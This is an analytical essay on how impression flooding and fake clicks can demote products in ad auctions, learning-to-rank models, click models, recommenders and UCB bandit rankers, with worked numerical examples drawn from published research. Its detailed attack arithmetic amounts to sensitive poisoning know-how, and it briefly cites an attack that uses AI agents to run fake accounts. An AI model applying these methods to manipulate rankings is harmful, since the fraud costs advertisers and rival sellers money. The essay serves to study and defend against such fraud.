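The proof divides the price of each click among the impressions before it. Suppose the runner-up's score is 1.2 cents, as in the example, and the window contains just one click. The estimated CTR is then one divided by the number of impressions since the previous click, so a click that comes 50 impressions after the last one costs 50 × 1.2 cents, or $0.60. The proof assigns 1.2 cents of this to each of the 50 impressions.

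Now an adversary inserts a fake click after the first 20 impressions. The fake click is the 21st impression, so it costs 25.2 cents. The genuine click comes 30 impressions later and costs 36 cents. The advertiser pays 61.2 cents in total instead of 60, only 1.2 cents more than without the fake click.

The same reasoning covers longer windows. With a window of 100 clicks, each impression stays in the calculation for the next 100 clicks, and each of those clicks adds p/100 to its charge, so its total charge cannot exceed p. Impressions from before the attack also take some charges, but their expected total does not grow with n, so its contribution to the average approaches zero. The average in the honest sequence is also about p, so the adversary gains nothing.

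Proposition 1 shows how an impression window fails the same test. The adversary divides the traffic into blocks as long as the window and makes a share ε of the impressions false. He clicks all the false ones in one block, none in the next, and so on. At the start of a block with fake clicks, the estimate still reflects the block without them. It is therefore too low, and the price per click is too high, just when the clicks arrive. Later the estimate is too high and clicks are cheap, but there are fewer of them. With a true CTR of λ, the average payment per impression is approximately

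p × (1/2 + 1/a) × ln(1 + a), where a = ε / ((1 − ε)λ)

For an ad with a 2% CTR and 10% false impressions, a is about 5.6 and the advertiser pays about 28% more per impression. The attack would be conspicuous, though, because on average nearly three quarters of the clicks would be fake and the CTR would swing between 1.8% and 11.8%.

Fake clicks cause most of the increase. If the adversary uses the same 10% but never clicks, and puts all the false impressions into every second block, the CTR alternates between 2% and 1.6%. The same calculation then gives an increase of about 0.4%. Proposition 1 is a good argument against impression windows in general, but it is little help in judging the harm from unclicked impressions.

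### What the theorem does not protect

Payment per impression is also a lenient measure when many of the impressions are false. In the earlier example of the one-click window, if 50 false impressions arrive before the genuine click, the click costs $1.20 instead of $0.60. The average is still 1.2 cents per impression, so the estimator passes the test, but the advertiser pays twice as much for the same customer. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that a false impression costs as much as it would if the search engine sold ads by the impression.

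They consider that acceptable because the attacker would need so many false impressions. If clicks cost $1 and one impression in a hundred gets a click, it takes a million fake clicks or 100 million false impressions to cost an advertiser $1 million. This argument was stronger in 2005 than it is now, because the scrapers that Reddit is suing allegedly loaded about 200 million Google result pages a day.

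More importantly for impression flooding, the theorem assumes that the same ad keeps winning and that the runner-up's score stays constant. Immorlica and colleagues think this usually holds when advertisers seldom change their bids and the top two scores are not close. But an attacker who wants to push an ad down is trying to make the assumption false.

At a CTR of 2%, a window of 100 clicks covers about 5,000 impressions. Adding 100,000 false impressions lowers the estimate to 100/105,000, or about 0.095%. The shop's $1.00 bid now gives it a score of less than a tenth of a cent, below the rival's 1.2 cents, so it loses the slot. To keep the slot, it would have to bid over $12.60.

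If it did so, the false impressions would add $1,200 to its bill over the next 100 clicks, again 1.2 cents per impression. The theorem would still hold, but few lamp shops could afford that bill. A click window can therefore be fraud resistant in the technical sense and still let a flood of false impressions push an ad out of first place.

With a longer window of 4,800 clicks, the same flood leaves the estimate at 1.41%, and the shop keeps the slot. A 30-day time window does equally well, so the protection comes from the amount of history rather than from counting in clicks.

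### Ranking by bid alone

Overture, later Yahoo's search advertising division, avoided the problem by ranking ads by bid alone. *Implementing Sponsored Search in Web Search Engines*, by Feng, Bhargava and Pennock, gives an example of how this can reduce revenue. Advertiser A would pay 0.8 per click and gets a click from 30% of users in the top slot. Advertiser B would pay 0.7 and gets a click from 70%. Ranking by bid puts A first at a price of 0.7, so the search engine earns 0.21 per search from that slot. Ranking by bid times CTR puts B first at a price of 0.4, so the search engine earns 0.28 and more people find something they want.

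Feng and colleagues simulated auctions with 15 advertisers and five slots, in which ranking by bid times CTR earned at least as much as any other rule they compared. Ranking by bid alone did nearly as well when the advertisers who would pay most were also the most relevant, which the researchers thought likely in practice. It did badly when those advertisers were the least relevant. Removing irrelevant ads beforehand fixed much of this problem, and with a well-chosen cut-off, bid ranking matched or slightly beat bid times CTR. But the simulated filter was perfectly accurate. Human editors would make mistakes and cost money, and using CTR to filter the ads would make the ranking vulnerable again.

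Overture still seems to have been slightly vulnerable to a flood of unclicked impressions. Feng and colleagues note that Overture could shut down listings that did not get enough clicks. If it judged this by CTR, a large enough flood could have removed a competitor's ad, though a smaller one would not have changed the ad's rank.

On February 5, 2007, Yahoo stopped ranking ads by bid alone and began to include ad quality, according to Search Engine Land's *New Panama Ranking System For Yahoo Ads Launches Today*. The research firm comScore found that the click-through rate on Yahoo's search ads was 5% higher in the first week than in the week before the change, and 9% higher in the second, according to figures posted by Brett_Tabke (2007) in *Panama Gaining Traction*. comScore calculated the rate by dividing ad clicks by searches in a sample of a million US internet users, according to FloorDaily's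 *Yahoo!’s New Model Improves on Click-Through Rates*. Three weeks of data without a comparison group are not enough to separate the effect of the new ranking from other changes, but the rise is in the direction that Feng and colleagues' model would predict.

An operator could also keep clicks in the ranking and drop impressions. *A Novel Method to Calculate Click Through Rate for Sponsored Search* (2014) proposes dividing an ad's clicks by the clicks on all ads. Unclicked impressions then have no effect, but an ad that rarely appears will have a small share of the clicks even if people like it a lot. The measure also lets an attacker lower a rival's share by clicking other ads.

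### Selling a percentage of the impressions

In Goodman's solution, the advertiser pays for a share of impressions instead of for clicks. For example, he might pay $1 for 10% of all impressions on the word "camera" for a week. If there are R real searches and F false ones, he gets 0.1 × R real impressions and 0.1 × F false ones. The false impressions cost him nothing extra and don't reduce the number of real ones he gets.

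The search engine also no longer needs to estimate an advertiser's CTR. People's preferences still matter through the bid, because an advertiser who gets more customers from each real impression can afford to pay more for his share.

This works only if the search engine picks the ad at random for each search, independently of earlier searches. If 100 ads took turns, an attacker could search once to see where the rotation was, then run enough searches to bring his own ad up next. Reshuffling the order after each full round is not enough. With two advertisers, seeing the rival's ad twice in a row means a new round has begun and the attacker's ad comes next. He can stop there and hope the next search comes from a real user.

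Percentages also work badly for ads that match many different searches. Goodman imagines an advertiser who knows that the only real searches are 100 for "digital camera". The advertiser creates 400 false searches for "camera" and buys all searches containing "digital". A rival then buys 80% of searches containing "camera". The rival is due 400 of these 500 searches, and the search engine can give him the 400 false ones. To prevent this, Goodman would let advertisers match only the beginning of a phrase, or only the end. The pattern "* camera" would cover "digital camera" but not "camera bag".

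The advertiser also takes on more risk. He pays the same if interest in the product collapses, and he has to work out what a tenth of the traffic is worth. A competitor can mislead him by running millions of false searches on a worthless keyword to make it look valuable, which Goodman calls misinformation fraud. The false impressions would no longer hurt an ad's CTR, but they could still lead an advertiser to overpay.

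Goodman suggests a compromise in which the search engine estimates the real traffic, charges less if fewer searches arrive and gives away the surplus if more do. This lets some fraud back in, but if the search engine overestimates real traffic by 10%, undetected false impressions can cost the advertiser at most about 10%. He also expected percentages to exist alongside pay-per-click ads, so advertisers who stayed with pay-per-click would still depend on their CTRs.

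Neither bid-only ranking nor percentage sales would solve the problem for a shop's unpaid results. Sellers do not bid for places there, so without CTR the shop would have to rank by something else, such as the product description or past sales. If it keeps CTR, it can at least repair a simple estimate once it finds the false impressions. Daswani and colleagues recommend subtracting them from the total, which in the 30-day example restores the CTR from 4,800/340,000 to 4,800/240,000, or 2%.

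## What the flood does to trained ranking models

A shop can repair a click-through rate by subtracting the false impressions, because it still has the click and impression counts. A trained ranking model keeps only its weights, which the false impressions may have changed before anyone notices the flood. The amount of damage depends on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Some losses count every unclicked impression against a product, while others skip any session without a click.

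Suppose 10,000 genuine searches for "desk lamp" have returned the same page of twenty lamps. Shoppers clicked the first lamp 1,800 times, the target in second place 600 times, the third lamp 400 times and a rival in fourth place 240 times. Nobody clicked more than once. An attacker then adds 10,000 fake sessions that show the same page. In the plain flood, the fake visitors click nothing. In the clicking variant, they click the rival in 500 sessions and nothing in the other 9,500. Some models also require the probability that a person looks at each place, so let it be 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for the first four.

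The table lists the target's figure first, then the rival's. The figures are for simple versions of the models, in which each lamp has its own estimate and training continues until the estimates stop changing.

| Model | Before | Plain flood | Clicking variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction: predicted CTR | 6.0%, 2.4% | 3.0%, 1.2% | 3.0%, 3.7% |
| Cascade: attractiveness | 7.3%, 3.3% | 3.3%, 1.4% | 3.3%, 4.3% |
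| Position-based: attractiveness | 10%, 8% | 5%, 4% | 5%, 12.3% |
| Inverse propensity weights: total weight of clicks | 1,000, 800 | 1,000, 800 | 1,000, 2,467 |
| Pairs: wins over the other lamp | 0, 240 | 0, 240 | 0, 740 |

The plain flood never puts the rival ahead of the target, just as with a simple CTR, because both lamps were on the page. The 500 clicks put the rival ahead. The other 9,500 sessions make those clicks less conspicuous, because without them every visitor in the batch would have clicked the same lamp in fourth place.

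### Models that predict each click

One common kind of model predicts the probability of a click for each impression. It computes a score s from what it knows about the lamp, the query and the shopper, and converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With y = 1 for a click and y = 0 for a non-click, the logistic loss is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

de Leon-Martinez and colleagues use the same formula for their position-based models, with p equal to examination times attractiveness. The slope of the loss with respect to s is p − y, so a training step of size η changes the score by η(y − p).

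At a predicted rate of 6%, a non-click lowers the target's score by 0.06η and a click raises it by 0.94η. The genuine data has about 16 non-clicks for each click, so the two effects cancel. The flood adds only non-clicks, and each one lowers the score slightly less than the one before because the predicted rate is falling. If the model trains on the whole log until its estimates settle, the target's predicted rate ends at 600/20,000, or 3%, the same as a simple CTR.

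Real models also have weights for features that products share, such as brand and material. A non-click lowers the weight of every feature the target has. If the features are simple yes-or-no labels, another lamp's score falls by

η × p × (number of features it shares with the target)

Suppose the model scores the target using its product number, its brand and the label "brass". With p still at 6%, one non-click now lowers the target's score by 0.18η. It also lowers the score of a brass lamp of the same brand by 0.12η and the score of another brand's brass lamp by 0.06η. Genuine clicks on those lamps will raise their scores again, but a new brass lamp has no clicks and would start with too low a score. Shared features also partly protect the target, because customers' clicks on the brand's other lamps raise its score too.

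Neural networks spread the error in a similar way. They represent each query and product by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and similar products tend to get similar embeddings. If the score is the dot product of the query's embedding and the target lamp's, a non-click pushes the "desk lamp" embedding away from the target's and therefore also away from those of similar lamps.

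The step size also limits a careless attacker. If the model has a weight for each visitor and all the false sessions come from a few accounts, the model soon learns that these accounts almost never click. Its predicted p for them approaches zero, so further non-clicks from them change the model very little. To keep doing damage, the attacker needs new accounts or anonymous visits.

### Models trained on pairs

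Other models learn from comparisons. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) describes Osmot, a search engine that turns clicks into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred result. A clicked result is preferred to every unclicked result above it. A clicked first result is also preferred to an unclicked second result, because eye tracking showed that people usually look at both.

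A single search without clicks yields no pairs, so the plain flood has no effect here. One false click on the rival yields three pairs, against the first lamp, the target and the third lamp. A common loss for such a pair is the logistic function applied to the difference between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(s_rival − s_target), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each training step raises the rival's score and lowers the target's by the same amount, η × σ(s_target − s_rival). If the scores start where the click-prediction model had them before the flood, this amount is 0.72η, which is as much as the target's score would fall after 12 unclicked impressions in that model. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of model may use different step sizes.

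Osmot groups a person's successive searches on one topic into a chain, so it can also learn from a search without clicks if another search follows it. If she clicks nothing in the first search and then clicks a result in the second, Osmot treats the clicked result as preferred to the top two results of the first search, on the assumption that she looked at them. A fake visitor could therefore search for "desk lamp", click nothing, then search for "reading lamp" and click any product. If the target was in the top two results for "desk lamp", this yields a preference pair that ranks it below the clicked product for that query.

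Radlinski and Joachims tested Osmot on simulated users who misjudged results to varying degrees. At the four noise levels, 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% of the pairs contradicted the true order. For comparison, human judges disagreed on about 14% of pairs from real searches. The ranking improved at every level, though less as the noise increased. These results are reassuring about ordinary mistakes, which affect many documents in both directions and partly cancel, but an attacker's 500 pairs against one lamp all err in the same direction, so they do not cancel.

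Comparing a clicked result only with those above it has another weakness. As Radlinski and Joachims noted a year later, each pair places the lower result on the page above the higher one, so reversing the whole list would satisfy every pair. In the lamp example, even the genuine clicks yield 240 pairs for the rival over the target and none for the target over the rival. Osmot counters this by giving some weight to the original ranking, so the number of false pairs needed to reverse two lamps depends on that weight.

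Their later method, FairPairs, avoids the problem by grouping neighbouring results into pairs, starting at either the first or the second result, and randomly swapping the members of each pair half the time. A click on the lower member counts as a vote against the one above it. The target in second place and the rival in fourth are never in the same pair, so false clicks on the rival cannot produce a direct vote against the target.

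The attacker could instead click whichever lamp appears just below the target. About half of those clicks would count, because the two lamps form a pair half the time. He could also collect votes for the rival over the third lamp and for the third lamp over the target, which together imply that the rival should be on top. The plain flood would show each pair without clicks, about equally often in each order, so it would favour neither lamp.

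### How click models assign the blame

The cascade model treats every fake session as one where the visitor saw the target and rejected it, because the fake visitor clicks either nothing or a lamp further down. In the genuine data, the model leaves out the 1,800 searches where the shopper stopped at the first lamp, so its estimate is 600/8,200, or 7.3%. The flood contains no such searches, and it lowers the estimate to 600/18,200, or 3.3%. This is a 55% fall, slightly more than the 50% fall in CTR.

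The flood also halves the target's attractiveness in the position-based model if the examination probability stays at 0.6, but this takes several passes over the log. After a non-click in second place, the model assigns a probability of about 4% that the shopper would have liked the target but never looked at it. The first pass lowers the target's attractiveness only from 0.10 to 0.071. The next pass starts from this lower estimate, so it attributes more of the non-clicks to dislike and gives 0.059. Further passes bring the estimate to 0.05.

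If a shop estimates examination from the same log, the model can attribute the missing clicks to either the target or its position. On a large site, it attributes nearly all of them to the target, because the 10,000 false sessions make up half of the target's record but hardly change the average for second place, which appears in every search. With little data, the split can depend on the model's starting values, as it did when de Leon-Martinez and colleagues fitted one position-based model from four different sets.

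Some click models fall between these two. In *A Noise-aware Click Model for Web Search*, Chen, Wang and colleagues describe one in which an unsatisfied user goes on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise leaves. If γ is 0.7, there is at least a 30% chance that a visitor who clicked nothing never reached the target, so the model discounts the non-click. A visitor who clicked the rival must have passed the target on the way down, so the model doesn't discount the non-click in that case. In this model, a session with a click on the rival therefore harms the target more than a session with no clicks.

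The shop could avoid guessing if it knew where people looked. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues built a model that uses this information, taken from eye-tracking records. When they fit it by gradient ascent, which improves the estimates in small steps, a non-click lowers a film's estimated attractiveness only if the person looked at the film. In the lamp example, shoppers looked at the target 6,000 times and clicked 600 times, so its estimated attractiveness is 10%. False sessions in which nobody looked at it would not change that estimate.

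The fitting method matters as much as the data. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues also fit the same model with a quicker formula that divides clicks by all showings, whether or not anyone looked. This formula would lower the target's estimate from 6% before the flood to 3% after it. A shop also has no eye trackers, so it would have to infer what shoppers looked at from scrolling and pauses, which software can imitate.

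### Discounting unreliable visitors

Another approach is to trust some visitors less than others. Chen and colleagues compared 16.18 million clicks on a commercial search engine with human ratings of the pages and found that more than 28% of the clicks were on pages the judges considered irrelevant. Their model gives each context a probability n of being noisy. It calculates n from 23 features, such as how long the visitor stays on pages she clicks and the fraction of her queries that end without a click. Once someone has looked at a result,

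P(click) = (1 − n) × r + n × b

where r is the result's relevance and b is the chance that a person in a noisy context clicks, whatever the result. If n is close to 1, neither a click nor a non-click reveals much about relevance. With r = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a non-click lowers r only about a tenth as strongly at n = 0.9 as at n = 0.

This could weaken a flood considerably, but only if the model classified the fake visitors as noisy. Chen and colleagues designed it to discount misleading clicks, and it learned to identify noise from searches whose results had human ratings. A visitor who never clicks may not be classified as noisy, because she has never clicked an irrelevant page. The fraction of her queries without clicks might still mark her as noisy, if that feature was associated with unreliable behaviour in the training data. An attacker could keep the fraction ordinary by having the fake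 visitors click other products.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on a month of logs from January 2011, with 1.17 billion searches. It improved two existing click models by 30% and 34% on a standard measure of prediction error. The researchers did not add false sessions to the logs, so these gains do not show that the model would resist an attack.

### Learning from weighted clicks

Counterfactual learning to rank uses old clicks to estimate how a new ranking would have performed. Its usual correction for position bias is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity q of a click is the probability that a user looked at that position, and the click gets a weight of 1/q. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applies this to a ranking method that tries to put clicked results as high as possible. In simplified form,

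loss = sum over clicks of (new rank of the clicked result) / q

Only clicked results add terms to this sum. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) likewise sums the loss over relevant documents and uses inverse propensities to correct for position. A session without clicks therefore adds nothing to the loss, so the plain flood has no direct effect.

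False clicks can change the order. The target's 600 genuine clicks in second place weigh 600/0.6, or 1,000, and the rival's 240 clicks in fourth place weigh 240/0.3, or 800. The loss is lowest when the lamp with the greater total comes first. Each false click on the rival adds 3.3, so just over 60 put it ahead. A ranking by raw CTR would require just over 360, because it gives no extra weight to clicks in fourth place. The weighting treats honest clicks more fairly by correcting for position, but it also makes false clicks low on the page more powerful. A click in a position where only one person in twenty looks counts as much as 20 clicks where everybody looks.

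In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) warns that such weights make estimates unstable when data are scarce. He proposes a method that aims to keep a new ranking at least as good as the current one, even if users behave adversarially. The method would not help a target that a flood had already pushed down in the current ranking.

Non-clicks can still affect training through the propensities, because the shop has to estimate them. Suppose it estimates them from each position's clicks per recorded impression. The first lamp appears on people's screens in 10,000 searches, but the twentieth in only 2,000. A scraper then loads 10,000 pages and scrolls to the bottom of each. The click rate halves in first place and falls to a sixth in twentieth place. The shop now underestimates how often people look at the bottom of the page, relative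 to the top, by a factor of three, so it gives clicks there three times too much weight. Flooding one product would hardly affect a large site's propensities, but scrapers that cover the whole catalogue might.

Some estimation methods can even err in the target's favour. Aslanyan and Porwal's method for eBay compares an item's clicks at two ranks. If shoppers clicked the target in fifth place and the false sessions then show it in second place, the method may underestimate how often people look at second place. The shop would then give too much weight to genuine clicks there.

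Newer methods may use non-clicks more directly. Inverse propensity weighting implicitly treats an unclicked result as irrelevant when it compares that result with a clicked one. *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (2020) addresses this by proposing weights based on a ratio of propensities. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) describes a method that reached its best performance with several orders of magnitude less data than inverse weighting. Doubly robust estimators generally combine a model's prediction with a correction for the difference between predicted and observed clicks. A non-click produces such a difference, so the efficiency of this kind of method probably comes with some exposure to floods.

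### Recommenders and impressions as negative examples

Many recommenders have no record of impressions. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes the usual data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where a 1 means positive feedback and a 0 means the interaction is unknown. A lamp the shopper scrolled past and a lamp she never saw both get a 0, so a false unclicked impression does not change the table.

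These systems still need examples of what a user does not want. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), which uses AI agents to run fake accounts, attacks recommenders trained with Bayesian personalized ranking. Bayesian personalized ranking applies the pair loss above to an item i that a user interacted with and an item j that she did not. An account that clicks nothing has no item i, so it contributes no pairs. An account that clicks the rival can yield a pair against the target only if the system picks the target as item j.

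How often the target becomes a negative example depends on how the system picks item j. If it picks at random from a catalogue of 100,000 products for each of the 500 false clicks, the chance that it ever picks the target is about 0.5%. If it picks from the other nineteen lamps on the page instead, it will pick the target about 26 times. This second method uses impressions as negative examples, and most of the impression-based recommenders that Pérez Maurera and colleagues reviewed also treat an unclicked impression as a sign of dislike. Picking from the page makes training more informative, because the user at least had a chance to see those lamps, but it also lets an attacker turn the target into a negative example.

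de Leon-Martinez and colleagues had one click and nearly 149 non-clicks for each screen of films. They kept only films that had appeared on the screen, which removed almost half of the negative examples. That is sensible for an honest log. But most of the 1,307 films in their data had a single click, so a film that had appeared 50 times would need only 50 false impressions to halve its click rate.

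A false pair from a fake account also affects genuine shoppers unevenly. A typical recommender scores an item by taking the product of the user's embedding and the item's. The false pair moves the target's embedding away from the fake account's, which lowers the target's score most for shoppers whose history resembles the account's. The attacker would therefore have to give the account a plausible history of clicks.

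### Why attacks with fake users do not settle the question

Research on poisoning recommenders is mostly about promoting items. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes an attack in which fake users give the target item high ratings and choose their other ratings to make the attack as effective as possible. On data from the review site Yelp, adding 0.5% of fake users put a randomly chosen item into the recommendations of 150 times as many genuine users. The attacked recommender trains only on existing ratings, so merely showing a product would not affect it.

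*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of fake accounts further. The attacker first finds a trigger item, a product that is easier to recommend to the intended customers than the target product. The fake accounts click or buy both products, so the recommender learns to associate them, and promoting the trigger also promotes the target. On Amazon book data with 0.1% fake users, the target reached the top twenty recommendations of 1.14% of the genuine users tested, while the closest comparable attack reached none. With 0.05% fake users, IndirectAD reached 0.38%.

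These results are impressive for so few accounts, but they don't show how well impression flooding works. The fake users in Mao and colleagues' experiments add clicks and purchases, which the recommender certainly counts. The experiments also limit the attack by number of accounts. On a platform with a million users, 0.05% is 500 accounts, while an impression flood might use no accounts and a very large number of page loads. Even if a product is easy to push into a recommender's results, it may be hard to push out, especially if the recommender ignores impressions.

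Researchers usually study demotion using ratings. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) calls it a nuke attack, in which fake users give the target the lowest possible rating. Unlike a one-star rating, which every rating-based system records as an explicit complaint, an unclicked impression counts against the target only if the system treats it as negative feedback.

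Fake accounts could demote a product indirectly by interacting positively with its rivals. If they promote enough rivals, the product may drop off a twenty-item list. This would probably be slow at Mao and colleagues' budget, since their promoted book reached only about one user in 88.

### Experiments that come closest

No published experiment appears to have added unclicked impressions to a log, retrained a ranking model and measured how far the target falls. The figures for the lamps follow from the models' formulas, but a production system with many features and several training objectives could respond quite differently.

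One attack in the paper by Wang and colleagues, which they call list poisoning, comes close to this flood. Malware in a shopper's browser replaces products on the page she sees, without changing the clicks sent back to the shop. The shop counts the target product as shown, but she cannot click it because it never appeared on her screen. This creates false unclicked impressions, but it requires control of real customers' browsers, and it replaces genuine sessions instead of adding new ones.

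Several experiments on federated learning resemble the clicking variant. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the ranking model on their own clicks and shares only the changes to the model. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) simulates three kinds of honest users, ranging from one who reads everything and clicks every relevant document to one who clicks almost at random. The false users in *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) also read everything, but they are most likely to click the least relevant documents. Good documents therefore appear repeatedly without clicks, next to bad documents that are clicked.

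*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) still includes this attack among its four tests, treating it as a realistic minimum because the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. But all these attackers try to ruin the whole ranking, and they click as well as withhold clicks. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the missing clicks from that of the false ones, or show how many sessions it would take to push one chosen product down the ranking.

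### Purchases and reading time

A shop can also train its ranking model on what happens after a click. Purchases are much harder to fake than impressions, but how much they protect the target depends on what the shop divides them by. Suppose one genuine click in ten leads to a sale, so the target has 60 sales and the rival has 24.

| Measure | Before | Plain flood | Clicking variant |
|---|---|---|---|
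| Sales per click | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 3.2% |
| Sales per impression | 0.60%, 0.24% | 0.30%, 0.12% | 0.30%, 0.12% |

The plain flood does not change the target's sales per click, and false clicks that lead to no sale lower the rival's. But ranking by this measure alone would be a mistake, because it would favour a lamp that hardly anyone clicks, as long as nearly everyone who does click buys it. Ranking by sales per impression avoids this and keeps the target ahead of the rival even in the clicking variant. However, the flood still halves the target's sales per impression, so the target falls behind lamps that were not on the page. A shop that multiplies predicted CTR by predicted sales per click has the same weakness, because the product is sales per impression.

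Training a neural network on purchases as well as clicks does not necessarily protect its purchase predictions from the flood. If the network predicts clicks and purchases from the same product embeddings, false non-clicks change the embeddings it uses for both.

Reading time, or dwell time, is how long someone stays on a page after clicking it. Radlinski and Joachims suggested using it alongside clicks because an appealing summary can attract people to a poor page. It also helps against false clicks if the fake visitors leave at once, and unclicked impressions do not change the average reading time per click. Reading time is easier to fake than a purchase because software can easily leave a page open. It may still be the best signal available for news articles and videos, which people rarely buy one at a time.

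Both signals are scarce for the products that most need protection. An estimate based on 25 events has a typical random error of about 20%. The target collects 25 clicks in about 420 genuine impressions but needs about 4,200 for 25 sales. At Taobao's average CTR of 2.1%, with one sale for every ten clicks, a product would need about 12,000 impressions for 25 sales. New lamps, expensive furniture and spare parts that sell a few times a year will not have that many. For these products, the shop must rely on clicks and impressions, or on shared features that a flood of impressions of a similar product may already have distorted.

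## Why a short attack can have lasting effects

A day of false impressions can keep a product ranked low for months, because the shop needs clicks from real shoppers to correct the estimate, and they can only click on a product they see. A lower estimate moves the product to a position where fewer shoppers look. The shop then collects less evidence about it, so the estimate stays low.

In the desk-lamp example, the flood doubled the target's impressions to 20,000, which halved its CTR from 6% to 3%. The lamp now needs another 40,000 genuine impressions to get back to 5%, even if the shop corrects perfectly for position. That takes 40 days if 1,000 shoppers a day see the lamp, but more than two years if it has dropped to a position that only 50 a day reach. Discarding old records removes the false impressions sooner but leaves few genuine ones.

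### How a ranking system explores

An online learning-to-rank system updates its estimates from clicks while it serves users. It must balance showing the products that have done best so far against trying products it knows little about. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the number of clicks it loses compared with always showing the best ranking. If the best ranking would have earned 40,000 clicks from a million visits and the system earned 39,000, its regret is 1,000. In a good system, regret grows more slowly than the number of visits, so the loss per visit shrinks towards zero. Linear regret means the system keeps losing clicks at the same rate however long it runs.

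One popular rule ranks products by an upper confidence bound, or UCB, which is the estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Golrezaei and colleagues analyse,

UCB = clicks / impressions + √(log T / impressions)

where T is the total number of visits and the logarithm is natural. With a million visits, log T is about 13.8. A new lamp with 10 clicks in 50 impressions has a UCB of 0.20 + 0.53 = 0.73. An established lamp with 1,500 clicks in 5,000 impressions has 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the new lamp goes first despite its lower CTR. If it really is worse, its bonus shrinks as impressions accumulate, and the established lamp returns to the top.

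CascadeUCB1 and PBM-UCB apply this rule to lists. CascadeUCB1 uses the cascade model and counts an impression only for the clicked item and those above it. PBM-UCB uses the position-based model and gives less weight to impressions in positions that people rarely examine.

The bonus should protect a neglected product, because few impressions give it a high UCB. But a false impression shrinks the bonus as much as a genuine one does. A flood of false impressions therefore lowers the product's estimate and also makes the system treat that estimate as more certain.

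### A million visits and 760 fake visitors

Theorem 1 of Golrezaei and colleagues shows how severe the effects can be, using an example with two products. Real customers look only at the product on top. They always click the better product when it is there, and click the worse one half the time. All the fake visitors arrive before the first real customer, in two phases of 2 log²(T) visits each. They click nothing in the silent phase, while in the clicking phase they click the worse product whenever it is on top and never click the better one.

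With T = 1,000,000, each phase lasts about 382 visits, so about 760 of the million visitors are fake. During the silent phase, the products take turns on top because each unclicked impression lowers the UCB of the product that received it. The table shows a run in which the worse product happens to be on top when the clicking phase begins.

| Stage | Better product, clicks / impressions | Better product's UCB | Worse product, clicks / impressions | Worse product's UCB |
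|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the silent phase | 0 / 191 | 0.27 | 0 / 191 | 0.27 |
| After the clicking phase | 0 / 191 | 0.27 | 382 / 573 | 0.82 |
| After 10,000 real customers | 0 / 191 | 0.27 | about 5,382 / 10,573 | 0.55 |

Real customers gradually bring the worse product's CTR down to its true value of one half. The better product's UCB stays at 0.27 because nobody sees that product. About 190 unclicked impressions have hidden a product that every customer would have clicked. The shop therefore loses half a click per visit, or about 500,000 clicks in all.

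The proof also covers runs where the better product appears more often during the clicking phase. Even then, the worse product is on top for at least half of the phase, so its CTR ends at one half or more. The better product's UCB is at most 1/√(log T), and real customers would have to ignore the worse product for a very long time before its CTR fell that low.

The theorem is asymptotic, with regret growing in proportion to T and the number of fake visitors growing only in proportion to log²(T). Golrezaei and colleagues state their bound on the chance of failure only for T of at least e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, so a million visits is just an illustration. Still, the same inequality gives a chance of less than one in a billion that the better product ever returns.

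### Why overestimates correct themselves

Suppose the attacker instead gave the worse product 382 false clicks and left the better one alone. UCB would show the worse product too often for a while, but real customers would click it only half the time, so its estimate would fall. By the formula, about 175 real customers would see it before UCB stopped favoring it, and the platform would lose fewer than 100 clicks. Underrating a product does more lasting harm because it takes away the exposure that would correct the estimate. Golrezaei and colleagues therefore expect less damage from fake users who always click, and also from those who arrive late, when the system already has genuine data.

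In this example, the attack can do lasting harm even without the clicking phase. If the attacker leaves after the silent phase, both products have a UCB of 0.27 and the next visitor is real. If she sees the better product, she clicks it and it stays on top. If she sees the worse one and clicks, it takes the lead and almost certainly keeps it, because the better product's UCB no longer changes. With ties broken at random, the worse product takes the lead this way in about a quarter of runs.

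Many versions of UCB use log t instead of log T, where t is the number of visits so far. The bonus of a hidden product then grows slowly, so the product is eventually shown again. The size of the bonus also matters. Wang and colleagues tested a short attack that erased every click on items other than the target for 2,000 rounds. None of the three UCB rankers they tested kept the target on top afterwards. The lists showed five of 50 items, so each item had about 200 impressions on average when the attack stopped. Their version of CascadeUCB1 has a bonus three times as large, about 0.6 at that point, which is enough to bring many items back into the list.

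### Ordinary click rates and longer lists

The two-product example also uses click probabilities that no shop would see. The better product stays hidden only if its bonus falls below the worse product's click probability p, which takes about log T/p² unclicked impressions, where T is the number of visits. With a million visits, that is 55 impressions if p = 1/2 but about 138,000 if p = 1%. The theorem's silent phase gives each product only 191, so 760 fake visitors could not permanently hide a lamp with a CTR of 2% behind one with 1%. The same attack would work on these lamps only if T had more than 4,300 digits.

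Golrezaei and colleagues expect smaller, more closely spaced click probabilities to help the attacker, because fewer false clicks could reverse the ranking of two similar products. Closer spacing does help in this way, but UCB also needs more evidence before it gives up on a product when all the click rates are low, so the overall effect could go either way.

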